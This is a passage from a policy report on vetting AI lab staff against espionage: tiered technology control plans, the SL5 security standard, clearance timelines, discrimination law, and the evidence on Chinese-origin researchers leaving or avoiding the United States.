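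The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop the partnerships. The memorandum did not require them to publish the terms or name the companies, so outsiders may not learn which labs get help with vetting. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the programme as voluntary. But the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies on military AI. A lab in a dispute with the Pentagon might hesitate to give it a list of employees.

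### A technology control plan with tiers

Companies that handle controlled technology have decades of experience with technology control plans. BIS looks for six elements in these plans: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, want AI labs to adapt the plans and to vet people according to the harm their access could do.

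Most employees, such as recruiters and accountants, would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people. People who query unreleased models or run biological and cyber tests would face a deeper review of their foreign ties. The few employees who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks. A lab could vet them using the government's guidelines for security clearances, which consider matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble. It could also keep checking them after they start.

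The middle tier has a precedent in the State Department's arms rules. Approved companies abroad can sometimes share military data with employees from third countries if they screen those employees for "substantive contacts" with certain governments. The company asks about regular travel, continuing contact with a government's agents, and business or financial ties.

The plan would also have to cover job changes inside the lab. Suppose the Chinese engineer from the earlier example joins to improve the software that schedules training runs, and three months later her manager asks her to help test an unreleased model. She should not get access to the model until the deeper review is complete. If the company checks only new hires, she would start the more sensitive work with only the vetting done for her first job.

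Vetting does not replace a licence. If BIS required one for the technology a foreign researcher worked on, she would have to wait for it even if she had passed the lab's own checks. A good plan would identify which roles involve controlled technology, so fewer people would have to apply.

### The SL5 standard

The most detailed private design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in the RAND Corporation's 2024 scheme. Security at this level is supposed to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable intelligence services, with perhaps 1,000 skilled people, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a preliminary version of the design in March. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but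 do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The draft gives every position at a lab one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for government clearances but checked only against sources that a company can lawfully use. Investigators also interview the candidate and the candidate's references for the top two levels. The promises that staff must make become stricter as the level rises:

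| Level | Added obligations |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Standard confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Giving notice of travel; accepting that sensitive operations need two people |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving |

The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if monitoring turns up something worrying. Only people at level 5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort. Two of them must be there at all times, so a spy would need an accomplice or a colleague who failed to notice.

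These areas would follow government standards for secure intelligence facilities, which include soundproofing. Under the proposal, how much of those standards to apply would depend partly on whether a lab wanted to protect its algorithms as well as its weights. That is sensible, since an eavesdropper can learn a training method from a conversation but not a model's trillion parameters.

The levels fit training know-how less well because they depend on a person's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. A researcher who knows why the last three training methods failed, but has no need to handle the weights, might get a fairly low level even though a rival would be eager to hire her. Khawam and Schnabel's top tier has the same weakness. A lab could fix this by also assessing what a person could teach a competitor, although managers would find that much harder to judge than which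 files she can open.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private vetting would be good enough against the adversary they have in mind. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legislation. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and is preparing a further version and guidance on how to apply it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5 that includes personnel security.

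### Formal clearances

The National Industrial Security Program governs how private companies handle the government's classified information. A lab can join only if a federal agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it for work that requires classified access, so wanting better vetting is not enough. The lab must then sign a security agreement, show that it can protect the information, and get clearances for its senior manager and the officials responsible for security and insider threats. The resulting approval is called a facility clearance, though it applies to the company as well as its buildings.

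The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of the programme, also checks companies for foreign ownership, control or influence. A company must disclose, for example, large foreign shareholders, foreign directors, and debts or income from abroad. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no board seat, DCSA may require little more than a formal resolution keeping the investor away from classified work. If a foreign company owns the business outright, DCSA may insist that cleared American citizens run it with almost no involvement from the owner. Officials would need to examine the rights that SoftBank of Japan received with its investment in OpenAI, but a minority investment would not normally disqualify a lab.

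USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* points out that an engineer cannot apply for a clearance on her own. Her employer or an agency has to sponsor her, and contractors are supposed to request clearances only for people who need classified information. A lab could not use the system to get free background checks on its whole training team, because most of the team would not need classified information unless Congress changed the law or the government took over more of the work.

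A contractor's first Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs: 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for officials to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. Because the decision now takes longer than the investigation, hiring more investigators would address less than half of the wait for a Top Secret clearance.

The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much shorter times, 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, but it covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. An employer planning a start date should use the longer figures, though DCSA can sometimes grant temporary access before it finishes vetting.

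### How much vetting is enough?

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, proposes bringing AI labs into something like the clearance system. He compares the labs to private nuclear facilities and argues that no company can defend itself alone against a determined state. He would leave low-risk models alone, but would treat the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets and require federal vetting and clearances for the staff. Arnold has written books on the harms of government secrecy, which makes his support for more of it here somewhat more persuasive.

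Arnold's plan is the only one of these designs that would plainly cover training know-how, but he does not address what would happen to the foreign researchers on a high-risk project. Under current rules they could not get full clearances, and some of them would have made the project possible.

Khawam and Schnabel would keep most of those researchers and judge each one by their contacts and conduct. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argued in a March 2026 brief that excluding people by nationality is "strategic self-harm", because talent goes elsewhere and China builds its own capacity faster. The institute accepts tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas. The two positions are close, and under both, labs would have the difficult task of deciding which work is sensitive.

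Both Arnold and the advocates of graduated vetting would concentrate on the most dangerous work. They disagree about whether a lab's own checks, with some government help, could identify someone recruited by a hostile service. Nobody has published a test of that. The Fuchs case suggests that clearances are fallible, since British officers had a report of the important fact about him and disregarded it. But a private investigator would probably never have seen that report, which is a good reason to want government help in vetting people for the few most sensitive jobs.

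### Discrimination law and background reports

An AI lab that hired only US citizens as a security precaution would usually be breaking the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits most employers from refusing to hire citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most recent green card holders because of their citizenship status. The Act makes an exception when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the employer to discriminate, but not when a company simply believes that citizens are safer.

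The Justice Department found that General Motors, while trying to comply with export controls, had required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. The deemed-export rule treats green card holders much like citizens, so GM did not need their passports to decide whether they required a licence. GM had also combined its export questions with the separate check of new employees' right to work in the United States. It settled in April 2023 for $365,000 in civil penalties.

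The safer procedure is to ask whether a person belongs to any of the groups exempt from the deemed-export rule, without asking which one. Only people who answer "no" need to give their nationality. A lab should also keep these answers separate from the form that verifies the right to work.

The citizenship provision does not cover people on work visas, so a lab can often refuse to hire an engineer on a visa because it would have to wait for an export licence. The Civil Rights Act separately prohibits discrimination by national origin, with a narrow exception for jobs that have legal security requirements. A lab that investigated the foreign relatives of its Chinese American staff, but not those of everyone else in the same role, would risk a lawsuit. Setting the depth of checks by role is therefore legally safer and fairer.

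California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act makes it harder for companies to use outside investigators. According to Just Security, the employer must describe the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would have to show the candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

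The right to a copy of the report is a problem if the report reveals how investigators recognise a foreign agent's cover story. But it also protects innocent people. An engineer with a common Chinese name might learn from her copy that the investigator confused her with someone who worked for a military institute. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send labs only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Under either approach, she would need another way to correct the mistake.

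### A lab with 5,000 staff

The burden of licences and clearances depends heavily on how many jobs they cover. In a hypothetical lab with 5,000 employees, 30% are foreign persons, 10% have green cards or refugee status, and 60% are US citizens. Labs do not publish these shares, so the percentages are assumptions. The example also assumes that the mix is the same in every role, that BIS requires a licence for every nationality, and that nobody may start covered work before officials decide.

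If 5% of roles are covered, the lab has 250 people in them, and 30% of those, or 75, need a deemed-export licence. Export licences of all kinds took 62 days on average in 2025. The delay is therefore

75 × 62 = 4,650 days,

or about 13 person-years away from the covered work. If the same roles required Top Secret clearances, 150 citizens would wait 243 days each, about 100 person-years in total. The other 100 employees could not get a full clearance at all.

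| Roles covered | People needing a licence | Person-years lost to licences | Citizens needing a clearance | Person-years lost to clearances | People ineligible for full clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (250) | 75 | 13 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% (1,000) | 300 | 51 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| All (5,000) | 1,500 | 255 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Most employees could do other work while they waited. Temporary clearances would reduce the delay, and so would exempting citizens of allied countries from the licence requirement. But the table assumes that the lab's applications would not lengthen the queue, which is doubtful for 1,500 licences, given how few people Commerce has usually licensed in a year.

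Most of this delay would come at the start, and BIS could avoid much of it by exempting existing staff, as it did for some quantum and chip engineers. Replacing people who left would still cause delays. If 20% of roles were covered and a fifth of the staff in them were replaced each year, the lab would need 60 new licences and 120 new clearances a year. It would lose about 10 person-years annually to waiting for licences and 80 to waiting for clearances. If a clearance took eight months, the training run an engineer was hired for might well finish before her clearance came through.

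Requiring clearances for fewer roles would help more than processing them faster. If officials halved the wait for clearances, a lab that required them for every role would still lose about 1,000 person-years, two and a half times as much as it would lose by requiring them for a fifth of roles at today's speed. Even instant decisions would not help the 400 people in that fifth who are ineligible.

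Covering 5% of staff, or 250 people, looks manageable under either deemed-export rules or security clearances, and might be enough to include everyone who can copy the weights of the best model. But it would probably leave out many of the engineers who know how to train the next one. To include them, the lab would have to cover closer to 20% of staff, and at that level a clearance requirement would remove 400 people from their jobs.

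### What vetting can do about memory

Vetting lets a lab choose who will acquire its tacit knowledge. This is an advantage over the deemed-export rule, which depends on nationality, and over trade-secret law, which mostly helps after a theft. Vetting also lets the lab notice some changes in an employee's life. If she has to report foreign contacts, the security team may learn that a recruiter from Shanghai has approached her before she decides how to answer.

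Monitoring is much better at catching someone who copies files or records a meeting than someone who passes on what they remember. Requiring an engineer to disclose friendships with people at other labs might discourage some conversations, but her employer still would not know what was said in the rest.

The SL5 draft's restrictions on former staff come closest to protecting knowledge after a person leaves, but in California they generally could not include a ban on joining a competitor. Even former employees who held a government clearance still remember what they learned, though they are bound to secrecy for life.

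Suppose a lab vets a Chinese engineer thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. Two years later, officials in China threaten her parents, and she tells the lab. It can revoke her access to the weights that day, and it should probably thank her for reporting the threat. But she will still know how the lab trains its models, and the officials could still threaten her parents to get that knowledge.

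## Scientists who left the United States

Strict security rules can drive a scientist out of the country, and she takes what she remembers with her. Such rules can deprive an AI lab of a foreign researcher's work in three ways: she may never come to the United States, she may come and later leave, or she may stay but lose access to the work she does best. All three slow the lab down, but only a researcher who leaves can take its secrets to a rival.

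### Qian Xuesen

The most famous example is Qian Xuesen, who came from China as a student in 1935 and became one of America's leading rocket scientists. He earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he held a clearance for secret military research while still a Chinese citizen. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers, and in 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

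In June 1950 the government revoked Qian Xuesen's clearance because it suspected that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. He could no longer do much of his research, and within weeks he decided to return to China. Officials stopped him from leaving because of what he knew. They seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks and restricted his movements around Los Angeles for five years, even though immigration officials had meanwhile ordered his deportation as a communist. He sailed in September 1955, after talks with China about American prisoners.

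The next year China put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970.

Qian had help building China's missile programme. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union supplied China with R-2 missiles, drawings and advisers, and the first ballistic missile China built was a copy of the R-2. Other scientists who had trained abroad also returned, and thousands of engineers did the detailed work. China's atomic bomb programme suggests that it would very likely have built missiles without Qian, though probably later. Qian could tell China's leaders what a missile programme needed and train the people to run it.

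Qian Xuesen's five years of confinement presumably made him less useful to China, since he had no access to secret American work while rockets were improving quickly. But judgment about how to organise a large project stays useful longer than technical detail, as Liang Mong-song's career in chips also suggests.

We cannot be certain that Qian left because he lost his clearance. His father was in China, and the new government there wanted its scientists back. But his application for US citizenship is good evidence that he had planned to stay. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who knew him, had argued in 1950 that Qian was worth several army divisions and that the US government should not let him go. Kimball later called the government's treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

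### The China Initiative

The China Initiative is a better test of how often this happens than one man's case. The Justice Department launched it in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage, and many of its targets were university scientists accused of hiding links with Chinese institutions. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) count about 150 academics under open investigation and two dozen facing criminal charges in *Caught in the Crossfire*. In one case, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped all charges a year later. The department formally ended the programme in February 2022, though *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* describes the change as partly a renaming.

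Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

The survey probably overstates the fear. An Asian American scholars' group sent it through professional and alumni associations, and people affected by the Initiative were more likely to answer. Respondents also knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both problems but point out that two similar surveys had similar results.

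Scientists were also afraid for reasons other than the Initiative. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which had become more prominent during the pandemic. In the previous year, 83% had been insulted outside work. Xie and colleagues adjusted for these insults and still found that fear of doing research and feeling unwelcome predicted thoughts of leaving. This is reasonable evidence of a link, but nobody had asked these scientists the same questions before 2018.

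### Did more of them leave?

Xie and colleagues also tracked actual moves, using the addresses on scientific papers. They counted a scientist with a common Chinese surname as leaving if the person's first paper came from a US institution and later papers came only from China. Their yearly totals, added up across fields, are:

| Year | Engineering and computer science | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85 | 490 |
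| 2015 | 110 | 715 |
| 2018 | 196 | 1,062 |
| 2021 | 298 | 1,490 |

The paper reports that the trend "picked up speed" after 2018. Whether it did depends on how one projects the earlier trend forward. Yearly departures rose by 347 between 2015 and 2018, and another rise of that size would have brought them to 1,409 in 2021. Projecting the average rise since 2012 instead gives 1,348. The actual number was 1,490, which is 81 above the first projection and 142 above the second. But in percentage terms growth slowed, from 49% between 2015 and 2018 to 40% between 2018 and 2021. The Initiative may have added about a hundred departures in 2021, or none.

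The pandemic complicates this further. Departures rose by only 42 in 2020 and then by 275 in 2021, perhaps because people postponed their moves. China was also offering more money, prestige and good collaborators, and departures had been climbing for more than a decade before the Initiative.

The method has its own weaknesses. A student who always intended to go home after her doctorate counts as a departure. So does a professor with posts in both countries who drops the American one, even if he already lived in China. Many scientists were giving up double posts at the time because investigators were looking for such arrangements.

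Xie and colleagues refer to an "exodus" of senior academics, but also write that the number who returned to China was very small relative to all Chinese American scientists. One of them, Song-Chun Zhu, directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. A popular article on Chinese social media thanked President Trump for sending him back, but the offer of an institute to run may have mattered at least as much.

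### Chinese researchers in American AI

Figures for AI researchers are newer but do not include citizenship. Most studies define a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. Many researchers counted as Chinese are therefore now US citizens or green card holders, whom the deemed-export rule does not affect.

Researchers of Chinese origin make up a large part of the field. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* puts researchers of Chinese and American origin at 75% combined, which leaves 37% for the Americans. The 38% and 75% figures are both based on researchers who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the newest edition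 of the same series, from September 2026, finds that the Chinese share at US institutions has risen by another four percentage points.

Most Chinese students who come to the United States for doctorates have stayed. An often-repeated CSET figure is that 91% of those who earn AI doctorates are still in the country five years later. According to a later CSET notice, however, the data run only through 2018, so they cannot show the effect of the China Initiative. Xie and colleagues cite 87% for Chinese doctorates in all sciences. Their main text says these people "have stayed", but their supplement defines the figure as the share who intended to stay.

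*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a small study, provides the best recent evidence. It followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS that year. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share going to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, but there was clearly no mass departure during years that included the China Initiative, the pandemic and long visa delays.

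Ten people can still matter a good deal. Two of them founded companies, two took senior AI jobs at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, in 2023. As with Qian, it would be a mistake to credit the success of the Kimi models to one returnee. It would also be a mistake to assume that Yang left because of a security rule, since Sheehan and Zhuang do not report his reasons and starting a company in Beijing had become attractive in itself.

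These studies can miss engineers who know a great deal about training frontier models, because frontier labs publish few of their training methods and those engineers may never appear among a conference's authors. The people with the most valuable secrets could be leaving at a higher or lower rate than the researchers the studies count.

### Those who never come

The clearer change is among researchers who stay in China from the start. The Carnegie Endowment's new study of more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors found 41% of them working in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the United States led by 46% to 27%. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the study's data came from career histories that researchers enter themselves on the conference's submission platform.

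China's lead came mostly from training more researchers, most of whom stayed, rather than from migration. Of every 100 authors in 2022, 46 had first degrees from China and 57% of those worked there, which makes about 26 in China and 20 abroad. In 2025, 57 of every 100 had first degrees from China and 69% of those worked there, or about 39 in China and 18 abroad. Chinese-trained researchers working abroad therefore made up nearly the same share of all authors in both years.

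The study's most quoted figure, a ratio of 30 to 1, compares people of Chinese origin in the United States with people of American origin in China. It therefore does not measure how many Chinese researchers return. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the ratio as 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States for every one who moved from the United States to China, which makes it sound as though hardly any go back.

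The Carnegie Endowment suggests two likely reasons why more Chinese graduates stay at home: China's AI industry has more jobs for them, and US visa rules have become tighter. It does not try to separate their effects. The jobs in China would have had a large effect even if US policy had not changed.

Visa rules probably affect AI labs mainly through students. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). In Xie's survey, 86% of the professors thought it was harder to recruit top international students than it had been five years earlier, though borders had been closed for part of that time. In the Quincy Institute's brief on talent, Simon (2026) argues that the United States has had an exceptional "capture effect", drawing in able Chinese students and keeping them. If fewer students arrive, the effect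 weakens several years before the change appears in retention figures.

A researcher who stays in Beijing will probably work for a Chinese competitor. Some officials may still consider her absence no great loss, because she cannot take an American lab's secrets home. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a Hoover Institution and Stanford study that found China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. Neither the deemed-export rule nor a clearance requirement in San Francisco can restrict what they know.

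Tacit knowledge also moves less freely in both directions. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a CNA article, quotes Li, an analyst at a Singapore research school, who expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. Officials who want to protect American know-how might welcome that, but American labs have also learned from people who came from abroad.

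### Those who stay but lose access

A researcher who keeps her job but is no longer allowed to work on the best model still counts as retained. Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 people at US institutions, and that count would be the same even if all of them had lost access to sensitive projects.

The nearest evidence comes from medicine. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, investigated scientists over undisclosed foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* studied scientists who stayed in the United States. It found that life scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less afterwards than would otherwise be expected, and that their work had less impact. The study also included interviews with 12 scientists, about half of Chinese heritage. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects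 with Chinese institutions, and two had lost their NIH funding for several years.

The comparison with an AI lab is loose, because the NIH was discouraging collaboration abroad and a lab would be restricting access at home. An engineer whom a lab moves off its main training run can also still do other useful work, which a biologist without a grant may not be able to do. But the lab loses her help on the project where it presumably needed her most, and no outsider would notice. Qian was in this position in the summer of 1950, when he had lost his clearance but kept his professorship, and he decided to leave within weeks.

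### Since June 2026

There is very little evidence that the order excluding Anthropic's foreign staff drove anyone away, and no public report seems to link it to a named researcher's departure or a refused job offer. This is not surprising, because the staff regained access to one of the two models after two weeks, and foreign researchers who turn down American jobs rarely tell the press.

Reports of scientists moving to China are weak evidence of the order's effect. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026), which described a growing number of AI researchers going back, was published nine days before Commerce sent its letter. *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (South China Morning Post, 2026) appeared four weeks after the letter, but it covers the whole year to July and all of science. A professor who moved in that period would normally have arranged the job long before June.

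When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it warned investors that immigration policies "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). It also warned that the government might single it out over its views on AI policy, including through "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither warning means that people have left.

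Rahman reports that the government approved H-1B visas for 219 Anthropic workers between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. This suggests that the people most exposed to a deemed-export rule at Anthropic number in the hundreds. The figure is not a count of the company's foreign staff, because some of the 219 will have left or received green cards, and other foreign employees work on different visas.

Even if more researchers leave or stay away, it will be hard to show that export controls are the reason. The administration imposed a $100,000 fee on some new H-1B petitions in 2025, which the courts have blocked for now, and has proposed another of $103,265. It also wants to end the 60 days that workers on these visas have to find a new job after losing one. Any of these could matter more to an engineer in Bangalore than a licence for model weights. The labs could partly test the effect of export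 controls by comparing how many foreign candidates accepted their offers before and after June, but none has published such figures.

### What keeps people, and what a departure costs

One reason not to worry too much about departures is that the best AI jobs are hard to match elsewhere. Researchers at leading US labs have very high pay, more advanced chips than they would find almost anywhere else, and some of the best colleagues in the field. The Carnegie Endowment's figures for 2025 still show a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. China has tried hard to change this with a new visa for scientists and lucrative grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), but its reported travel limits on AI staff probably make recruiting harder.

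These attractions have probably kept many people in place despite considerable hostility. But two of the three, the lab's chips and colleagues, depend on access. An engineer who may not touch the best model loses much of their benefit, although her salary stays the same. A strict control therefore weakens her reasons to stay, and past retention rates are likely to overstate how many people would stay under one. Engineers who leave may also go to AI labs in London or Toronto, where they would do much less harm to American security than in China.

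Keeping secrets from a hostile government could still justify some departures. Suppose US labs employ 1,000 foreign engineers on sensitive work and five of them would eventually pass secrets to China. A rule that removes all 1,000 from that work stops the five from getting anything new. If it also causes more than five others to join Chinese labs, and each brings as much useful knowledge as a spy would have sent, the rule does more harm than good. A spy who stays is probably worse than an engineer who leaves, because he can keep sending new secrets and might steal the model weights. If one spy does as much damage as ten departures, the rule does more harm than good only when more than 50 engineers, or 5% of the total, join Chinese labs.

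For comparison, about 10% of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed went to Chinese institutions over six years, for all reasons combined. A rule that raised this share to 15% would cancel the whole benefit. All the numbers in the example except the 10% are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The answer depends heavily on the number of spies, which is the hardest to guess.

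The risk that restrictions will drive staff to leave is a reason to restrict model weights more than know-how. An engineer who resigns because she can't open the weights file leaves without it, but if she resigns because her colleagues can no longer discuss training with her, she still knows everything they told her before the rule. The same risk is a reason to treat current staff more gently than new recruits, as BIS did for some chip engineers in 2024, because someone who has spent three years on the training team could take many secrets to a competitor, while a recruit who declines the job has none to take.
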